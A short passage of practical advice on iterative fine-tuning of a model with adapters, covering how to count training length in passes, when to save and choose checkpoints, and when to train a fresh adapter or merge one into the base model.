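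Within a round, the developer should set the length of training in passes over the data, not in steps, so that a smaller training set isn't repeated more often. One or two passes are a sensible first attempt for a few hundred examples. Saving several checkpoints per pass lets the developer return to one from before overfitting began. The developer should choose between checkpoints by the accuracy of their generated answers, as when choosing between rounds.

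The most cautious default is to train a fresh adapter each round on the accumulated correct answers, because it can't carry overfitted weights forward. Merging the adapter into the base model makes sense if a single adapter has stopped improving on the training problems and a higher rank would need too much memory. A developer who merges should keep the adapter from every round, so that a round that damages other abilities is easy to undo.
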